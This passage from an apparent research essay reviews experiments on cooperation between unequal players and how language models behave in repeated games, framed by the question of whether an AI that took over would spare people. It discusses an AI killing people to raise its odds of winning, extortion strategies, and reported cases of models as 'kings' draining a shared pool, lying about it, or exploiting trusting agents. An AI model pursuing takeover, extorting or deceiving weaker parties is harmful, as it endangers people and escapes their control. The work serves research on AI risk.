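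Matolcsi offers the planets mainly to influence what an AI does after it has won, and the offer would restrain it much less during the takeover. He would reduce the offer for every person the AI killed. But by Ord's figures the reachable universe contains about 15 billion galaxies, so raising its chance of winning by even one in a billion would be worth 15 galaxies to the AI. If killing people raised its chance by that much, the prospect of losing ten planets would not dissuade it.

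## Experiments in which people hold unequal power

Economists have had thousands of people play repeated games for money. In some of these experiments, one player can punish harder than the other, earns more, or can replace the other with someone new. The results show how closely people follow the incentives the theory describes and how the weaker player responds to a bad deal.

### Players of equal strength

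In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran one of the first experiments on the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they raised the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent, which suggested that the prospect of future rounds had little effect on cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, attribute this weak effect to a lack of practice. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played one repeated game for each probability, against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, in which people played at least seven repeated games in a row. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

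| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, however likely they are to meet again. With practice, they learn to defect when another meeting is unlikely and to cooperate when it is likely.

Theory also predicts that mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium when δ is below a threshold. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, and 49 per cent when it was above. So people respond to the threshold, but about half still defect above it.

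One reason is that players don't know what their partner will do. The threshold of 0.35 for payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 is calculated for a partner who plays grim trigger. A player who thinks the partner is as likely to defect in every round as to play grim trigger should cooperate only if δ is at least 24/37, or about 0.65. At δ = 0.5, the player would have to be 74 per cent sure that the partner plays grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when δ is between the two thresholds, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-off games.

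Even above the higher threshold, cooperation depends heavily on how much a player loses when a partner cheats. In two of the experiments with δ = 0.875, the gain from cheating was similar, but the loss from being cheated was about ten times larger in one than in the other. In the seventh game, 86 per cent cooperated where the loss was small and about a third where it was large. When players are unequal, the weaker side usually loses more by trusting the wrong partner, so it would hesitate to cooperate even where cooperation was an equilibrium.

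About two thirds of the choices in the pooled data come from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that their main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

### Stronger and weaker punishers

People often hesitate to punish someone who could hurt them back. In a field study of littering, both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man for dropping litter, and fear of retaliation was the most common reason people gave for saying nothing.

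Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, tested unequal punishment power in a public goods game. Each member of a group of four received some money and decided how much to pay into a common pot. Contributions raised the group's total earnings, but each member could earn more by contributing nothing. Members then saw what the others had paid and could spend money to reduce one another's earnings. In the asymmetric groups, one member's punishments did more damage per unit spent than those of the other three.

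Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups with one strong member were as cooperative and as efficient as groups of equals. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more. The researchers could not predict this result in advance. A strong player might discipline free riders alone, so it would not matter if everybody else left the punishing to others. But a strong player also has less to fear from the rest of the group, so cooperation would depend on whether that one person cared about it.

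The comparison kept the group's average power to punish the same, so if one member was stronger, the others were weaker. In an invented example, a unit spent on punishing destroys 3 in a group of equals, while in an unequal group it destroys 6 for the strong member and 2 for each of the others. If all three weak members spend a unit each on punishing the strong one, they destroy 6, compared with 9 when three members of the equal group punish the fourth. The strong member therefore faced a smaller threat, but the others could still punish them. Players didn't learn who had punished them, so nobody could take revenge.

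In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) recruited 120 people in London to play 50 rounds in pairs, telling them only that a game would last between 20 and 100 rounds. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could pay 1 to fine the other, which made revenge possible. A weak player's fine took 1 from the other player, and a strong player's took 4. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same type and one against a partner of the other type.

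Bone and colleagues also let players sit out a round, to rule out coercion. Without that option, a strong player could defect every time and fine a partner who also defected. The weak partner would then lose 2 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it would have to accept being exploited.

They expected punishment to work best when the strong punished the weak, and it didn't.

| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner | Strong player, strong partner |
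|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Fined a defector after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Sat out a round | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |

People cooperated somewhat more when their partner was strong. After defecting, 48 per cent of players switched to cooperating in the next round if their partner had cooperated, compared with 10 per cent if the partner had also defected. Being fined did not make them more likely to switch. When one strong player exploited another, fining reduced cooperation. Only 22 per cent of offenders cooperated after being fined, compared with 71 per cent of those who were not fined.

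Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher. But when a strong partner had fined them for defecting and then cooperated, both weak and strong players fined the partner back more than a fifth of the time. Bone and colleagues suggest that heavy fines seemed illegitimate because people saw them as an attempt to get ahead. The figures are rough because the experiment gave only 107 chances to observe retaliation.

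I read this experiment mainly as evidence that weak players could still respond to a strong partner by withholding cooperation or sitting out. Withholding cooperation cost a strong partner just as much as a weak one. Weak players sat out almost one round in five against strong partners, and players of both types sat out more often after a fine. A strong player could therefore impose a heavier penalty, but couldn't take away the ordinary ways partners hold each other to cooperation. Bone and colleagues think punishment might work better on people who can't opt out, but they did not test this.

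### Unequal incomes

Players can also differ in how much they are able to give. If one player has much more than the other, the poorer player's cooperation may be worth too little for the richer player to mind losing it.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, work out when this happens. In their two-player version, each player receives an income every round and chooses how much to contribute. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the contributor's productivity and split the result equally. With a productivity of 1.6, a player who gives 1 gets back 0.8 and so loses 0.2, while the partner gains 0.8. Grim trigger can sustain full contributions if, for both players,

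δ × (what the partner's contributions bring me) ≥ (what my own contributions cost me)

If both players have an income of 24, full contributions cost each of them 4.8 and bring in 19.2 from the partner, so δ must be at least 0.25. If one has 36 and the other 12, full contributions cost the richer player 7.2 and bring in only 9.6, so δ must be at least 0.75. If the richer player has more than four times the other's income, no δ is high enough. Hauser and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, full cooperation is impossible if one player has too large a share of the income.

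Differences in productivity can offset the problem. An online experiment tested five combinations, with 436 recruits playing in pairs for at least 20 rounds. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated the five tests with 550 students in Beijing. The table shows the thresholds that follow from the condition above and the Beijing students' contributions.

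| Incomes | Productivities | δ needed for full contributions | Share of income contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | Between 55% and 70% |
| 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Not possible | About 55% |

In both experiments, pairs earned most when the richer player was also more productive. In Beijing, both players gave everything they had in 43.5 per cent of these rounds, compared with 18.3 per cent when the richer player was less productive.

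An AI that was richer and more productive than people would resemble the better case, and the condition shows why cooperation works there. A player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of every unit contributed and so loses only 0.05, which even a poor partner's contributions can make worthwhile. If patient, such a player could keep contributing with up to 13 times the partner's income. But an AI might be thousands of times richer than the people it dealt with, and its loss per unit would then have to be practically zero for it to keep cooperating.

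In the bottom row, people contributed more than half their income even though full cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Hauser and colleagues noticed that the richer player in such pairs often matched only the amount the poorer one gave and kept the rest. If each gives 12, contributing costs the richer player 4.2 and brings in 11.4 in return, so the arrangement holds at any δ of at least 0.37.

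Wang and colleagues then changed the rules so that the pot paid each player a fixed reward of 20 if the joint contribution reached a target, and nothing otherwise. Many international problems, such as preventing a dangerous degree of warming, work this way. With another 554 students, pairs with unequal incomes missed the target more often than pairs with equal incomes, regardless of who was more productive. The unequal pairs did worst in the early rounds. The same pattern appeared in groups of four. No one gains by dropping out when their share is needed to reach the target, so the players need to agree on how much each contributes rather than deter each other. Agreement can be difficult because a rich player can argue for equal amounts and a poor player for equal percentages, and both rules sound fair.

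In all these games the experimenters gave players new income every round, regardless of what had happened before, and no player could take another's income, so even the poorest could always keep 12. People facing an AI that could seize what they own would not have that guarantee.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can force an unequal split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without having more power than the partner. Roemheld extended their result to other two-player games.

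Suppose Row wants to gain twice as much as Column, measured above the 17 that each gets when both defect. Row remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in that round.

| Last round | Row's gain over 17 | Column's gain over 17 | Row's gain minus twice Column's | Row's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 13 | 13 | −13 | 87% |
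| Only Row cooperated | −17 | 20 | −57 | 43% |
| Only Column cooperated | 20 | −17 | +54 | 54% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is the number in the column before it added to 100 per cent if Row has just cooperated, or to 0 if Row has just defected. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 100 − 13 = 87. The number added is therefore the change in how likely Row is to cooperate. Over a very long game, Row's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever, so these changes must average zero. Each change equals Row's gain minus twice Column's, so Row's average gain must be exactly twice Column's, whatever Column does.

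Column can decide how much the two earn, but has no influence on how they share it. If Column defects in every round, both end up with 17. If Column cooperates in every round, Column averages 24.2 and Row 31.4, more than the 30 Row would get from mutual cooperation. A Column who tries out different behaviour and keeps whatever earns the most will end up cooperating all the time.

This works only if Row never gives way. Column can refuse to play along, and Row then loses 2 for every 1 that Column gives up. If Row expected Column to keep refusing, Row would do better to offer fairer terms. If both players use the strategy, they eventually defect against each other for good, because neither ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection.

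In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against computer programs, some extortionate and others generous. The generous programs bore the larger share of the loss when cooperation fell short. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but they earned less than the generous programs because people refused to cooperate fully with them. People lost money by refusing, but the programs lost more.

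Bin Xu and colleagues got a different result in 2016. They made the games much longer and told people they were playing against a computer. After some learning, people cooperated with the extortionate programs about as much as with the generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of them ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The two studies suggest that people resist extortion partly out of resentment, which wears off with time and is weaker towards a machine. I find this the most worrying result in the section, because an AI could be as patient and unbending as these programs, and everyone would know it was a machine.

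People may also resist less when they can't see what the other side is getting. Bone and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis and others in which a senior worker could tell a junior partner how much to put into a joint project, and could punish disobedience. Juniors did not obey when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but they were more likely to comply when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings.

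### Choosing and replacing partners

An extortionate program follows the strategy it was given. In 2016, Hilbe, Milinski and Kristin Hagel asked whether people would choose extortion themselves if they had more power than others. Their subjects played a repeated social dilemma in groups, and after every ten rounds only one randomly chosen member could replace another.

The threat of replacement made people more cooperative in general, but the member with the power often took most of the benefit. Almost half of those in the stronger position became extortioners, who cooperated much less while their partners kept cooperating. They earned substantially more than people in the same position who treated their partners fairly. So the power to leave can support cooperation when both sides have it, but it can also let one side exploit the other when only that side has it.

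When everyone can choose a partner, the outcome depends on how valuable each person is as a partner. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023), Stallen, Snijder and colleagues gave 336 people a high or low income and a high or low productivity, and had them play a public goods game in pairs for 24 rounds. The experimenters assigned partners to half of the participants, in groups of eight, and paired the other half according to the type of partner they asked for. Participants with both high income and high productivity paired up almost exclusively with each other. The rest were left with less valuable partners, and the gap between rich and poor grew.

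The strongest players in that experiment preferred to deal with one another, and nobody cheated or threatened anyone. AIs might also prefer one another if they could choose between trading with people and trading with other AIs.

### Fights that decide who is stronger later

In all the games so far, a longer future gives players more reason to cooperate. When a fight decides who holds power afterwards, theory predicts that a longer future gives them less reason to cooperate, and two laboratory studies support this prediction.

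In a 2011 study by Dustin Tingley, subjects repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed over time, which created the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue, and found that the more likely it was, the more often bargaining failed and produced a wasteful outcome. He called this the dark side of the future.

In 2014, Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas published an experimental test of their model of armed peace. Subjects could split a prize every round or fight once for all the later prizes. They fought more often when the game was more likely to continue.

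At δ = 0.5, a player who settles can expect 40 over the whole game. A player who fights has an even chance of gaining an expected 140 or losing the 30 already spent on arms, which averages 55. Many people would turn down that gamble, so someone who dislikes risk might keep settling at values of δ well above the point where the model predicts war. People nevertheless fought more as the future lengthened, which suggests that the incentive to fight is strong enough to affect how ordinary subjects behave.

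### What the players had at stake

The sums in these experiments were small, which makes it easy to refuse an unfair deal on principle. Bone and colleagues' subjects received an average of £16.69. Hauser and colleagues paid a dollar for taking part and an average bonus of $1.70, and Wang and colleagues' students earned about 64 yuan, or 9 euros.

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. People commonly reject low offers, but higher stakes seem to make them less willing to do so. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported on ultimatum games in poor villages in northeast India, in which the largest sum was a thousand times the smallest and equal to about 1,600 hours' wages. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and at the largest sum almost nobody did. If an AI controlled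 the supply of food or medicine, people would probably accept terms that students in a laboratory turn down.

The subjects also brought shared ideas of fairness to the games. In Wang and colleagues' games with a target, the most common outcome was for both players to contribute half of their income. When they built a computer model of how people learn in these games, the best-fitting version had players who wanted money and disliked unequal contributions. Versions in which players ignored each other's past behaviour could not account for the results of the original game, even if the players cared about fairness. An AI might reciprocate without caring about fairness, and the experiments give little evidence of how such a player would treat a weaker one.

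No one in these experiments could be killed, robbed or permanently disabled. Even the loser of a war in McBride and Skaperdas's game lost only the rest of that game's earnings. Strong players in the other experiments had to keep dealing with people who could still refuse to cooperate, which limited how far they could exploit their advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence about unequal bargaining than about decisive superiority.

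These experiments are also better evidence about the weaker side than about the stronger one. In dealings between humans and a superior AI, the humans would be the weaker side, and they might hesitate, walk away or give in much as these subjects did. Slightly more than half of the subjects who could replace others did not use that power to extort them, although extortion was profitable. Their restraint may come more from their upbringing than from the rules of the game, so an AI in the stronger position might not share it.

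## How current AI models play repeated games

The people in the laboratory experiments brought habits they had learned from dealing with other people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained mainly on text, including a lot of writing about game theory. Researchers have had these models play repeated games against people and against one another.

### People against GPT-5.2

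Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment at two British universities between March and June 2026. Each of 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 and an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. It started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The rest played against each other. The strategies in the table are estimates.

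| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated | Most common strategy among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% | Always defect or grim trigger (40% each) |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% | Grim trigger (56%) |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% | Always cooperate (40%) |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% | Tit for tat (40%) |

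A single chat made people much more cooperative with the AI, and further chats added almost nothing.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90 per cent or more of games, whether or not it could chat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, on average for 2.4 rounds. Against such a partner, a person can expect 150 points a game by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting. At 8 pence a point, the 40 per cent of people who seem to have always defected gave up about £3.60 in the one game that counted towards their pay.

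Earlier studies often found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. In 2018 Jacob Crandall and colleagues found that pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and a learning algorithm, bringing it close to the level between people. Anwar and Georgalos found that people who could chat did not cooperate less with an AI. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games and could be due to chance. The study had no group in which people played each other without chat, so it can't show whether people cooperate less with the AI when they can't chat. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, and the other two played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the difference in location to matter, but it affects both of their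 main comparisons.

The strategy estimates give the mix of six fixed rules that best explained people's choices, allowing for mistakes. Always cooperating, tit for tat and grim trigger look identical until somebody defects. In the groups that chatted with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so some people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may have had nothing to respond to.

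Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did. Players who said they would cooperate if the other did kept their word 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but players carried out only half of their threats to punish. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the empty threats to the participants, but the counts include the AI's messages, and the AI made about 545 of the 559 threats in the group that chatted before every round. So most of the empty threats must have been GPT-5.2's. People may have talked it out of punishing them, which is the weakness of grim trigger when players can renegotiate. An AI that retaliates reliably when there is no chat may be easier to exploit once people can apologise to it.

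### Models against models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another in four games that reward selfishness, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, the recent ones nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time.

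Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated with the same partner (δ = 0.8) | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners too | 0.23 |
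| A mediator that can play for those who choose it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

These results fit the theory of self-interested cooperation quite well. The same models defected in one-off games and cooperated much more in repeated ones, and they mostly cited their own payoffs in their written reasoning. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, the score for repeated games rose to 0.99. These results are encouraging about dealings between equals, but they also suggest the models would stop cooperating if there were no later rounds.

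The models did much worse when they had to judge strangers by their records. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity. AIs would have to judge records much better than this to protect humans by shunning other AIs that mistreat humans.

Contracts worked best, but they need something to enforce the payments. In these games the software did so automatically.

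Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that it hardly affected cooperation between fixed partners. This doesn't show that the models ignore the future, because every value they tried was above 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger in their prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in that game are 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for exploiting the other player, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A trial below the threshold, such as at 0.3, would be more informative.

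There is evidence that some models don't respond to the shadow of the future, the prospect of meeting the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with smaller models that anyone can download. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners were shuffled. Most of the models either cooperated heavily in both cases or cooperated more when partners were shuffled.

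Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had earlier models play short games of fixed length against each other, simple programs and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once. They did worse in games that need coordination. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to do the same thing but each prefers a different option, so a sensible pair takes turns. GPT-4 didn't take turns even with a partner that did. Many of the fairer outcomes that the folk theorem allows depend on taking turns, and players who can't may end up with an outcome that is worse for both.

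### One model advising both sides

In all these games each model played for itself. In practice, two people on opposite sides of a deal might both ask the same model what to do. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a few AI providers each advise many clients, who meet at random and follow the advice. Each provider aims to maximize its own clients' total payoff.

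The providers have no common code and don't exchange messages. They all know what share of the people each of them advises, and after every round they can work out how often people took each action. But no provider can see who advised any particular person.

Sharing an adviser can support cooperation even in a single round. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma and two providers that both recommend cooperation. If a provider with a share p of all clients switches to recommending defection, its clients get 37 when they meet the rival's clients, but only 17 when they meet each other. It does at least as well by recommending cooperation if

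30 ≥ 37(1 − p) + 17p, that is, p ≥ 0.35

This is the grim trigger condition with p in place of δ. A provider that cheats loses because its own clients often meet, much as a patient player who cheats loses because the same partner comes back. Cooperation can be an equilibrium without any later rounds when there are two providers of equal size, but not when there are three, because each then has a share of only 0.33.

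Being large can also be a disadvantage for a provider. A provider with 90 per cent of clients does best by recommending cooperation even if its small rival recommends defection. Its clients then average 27, while the small rival's average 35. Shaki and colleagues prove that a large enough provider always does worse than its small rival in a prisoner's dilemma, though in some other games the large provider does better.

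Their main result is an approximate folk theorem for the repeated game. The strategies bring patient providers arbitrarily close to the chosen payoffs, but a provider may still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

If too many people defect one day, the providers can tell that somebody changed its advice, but not who. Shaki and colleagues solve this in their proof by having the providers take turns under inspection. The inspected provider sometimes gives deliberately odd advice, on test days that only it knows. Suppose it advises 10 per cent of the people, so it can't shift the totals by more than 10 percentage points. If the totals move by 15 points on a test day, another provider must have cheated. The others then clear the inspected provider and move on to the next. If days with unusual totals are too frequent, and the inspected provider could have caused each of them alone, the others hold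 it to its minmax payoff for a fixed time.

This shows that providers could police one another without knowing who advised whom, which is more than one might expect. But the theorem promises less than its name may suggest:

- It allows bad equilibria as well as good ones, as every folk theorem does.
- Its equilibria are not necessarily subgame-perfect, so a provider might prefer not to carry out a punishment when the time came.
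- The floor applies to each provider's clients taken together. A provider could sacrifice some clients to benefit others.
- People whom no provider advises don't appear in the model at all.

Shaki and colleagues say their paper makes no claim about how AI providers behave today. A provider might care more about keeping its customers than about their payoffs, and customers might ignore its advice or switch to a rival. But the researchers cite work suggesting that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment.

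### When one model has more power

In most of these tests, the players have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one player more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, a player earns a third of whatever it takes out, plus a quarter of the total left in the pool. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses. Otherwise, it doubles, up to $120.

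In the equal version, each player can take up to 30. A "boss" has the same limit but moves after the other three and sees what they took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie about it. The table shows, for six of the eleven models Borah tested, how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

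| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kings also lowered their own earnings by taking too much. If the other three players each take 15 from a full pool, a king who takes the remaining 75 earns 25 and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 20 and the pool refills, for a total of 240 over 12 rounds. Taking everything earns more only in the last round. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that lasted, the king took little until then and a large share at the end.

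Thompson expects a patient AI with a monopoly to leave people enough to keep them producing. Most of these models failed to do this, although the calculation was easy. When Borah asked six of them directly whether to take everything at once or preserve the pool, they chose correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time, but they evidently didn't act on that knowledge in the game. A more capable model might avoid this mistake, although GPT-5 did worse as a king than the older GPT-4o.

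The weaker players couldn't talk, leave or punish the king, so the experiment shows how these models used power when only their own future income restrained them. It doesn't show how they would treat a different model or a person, because one model played all four roles.

Some models also take advantage of others that trust them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a game about diners who share a bill, where each gains by ordering an expensive dish while the others order cheap ones. The models announce their choices before they make them. A Llama model placed among Claude models ordered a cheap dish when the Claude models announced cheap ones, but the Claude models ordered expensive ones. The Llama model earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude models earned 2.62. A Claude model among GPT models earned the same as they did. The Llama model had no less formal power than the others, and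 lost because it believed them. According to the paper, this result depends on the game.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing a game-ending move. In each period, two models each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The outcomes rank in the same order as in Salib and Goldstein's table of attacking and ignoring. Because both models have the same power to attack, the game can test whether a model strikes first out of fear, but not whether a model certain to win would spare the other.

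### What these games can tell us

A model that plays tit for tat may be working out its interests or repeating a strategy from its training data. The results of Axelrod's tournaments are among the best known in social science, so the training data probably includes many accounts of them. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, many of the chat messages explicitly described tit for tat.

The models also play only for points, which give them nothing beyond success at the task they were given, whereas people in a laboratory can spend their winnings. An experiment that tells a model to maximise points may show how well it can reason about incentives, but not what it would do if it wanted something of its own.

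Results also change with details that should not matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. How much models cooperate also varies by developer and model generation, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking results by varying the model's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of its memory while keeping the game the same. By contrast, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices without being given personas. But a model can match people's average behaviour without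 sharing their reasons for it, so it may behave differently from them when the situation changes.

Bad behaviour in these games is more informative than good behaviour, because a patient player would cooperate with a partner who can retaliate, whatever its own goals. If a model depletes a shared pool when restraint would earn it ten times as much, there is reason to worry about giving it control of a real shared resource.

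A better test would use games in which theory predicts that repetition makes cooperation less likely. In McBride and Skaperdas's game of armed peace, for example, a longer future makes fighting more attractive. A model that followed its incentives would attack, while one that had only learned that repetition encourages cooperation would keep the peace.
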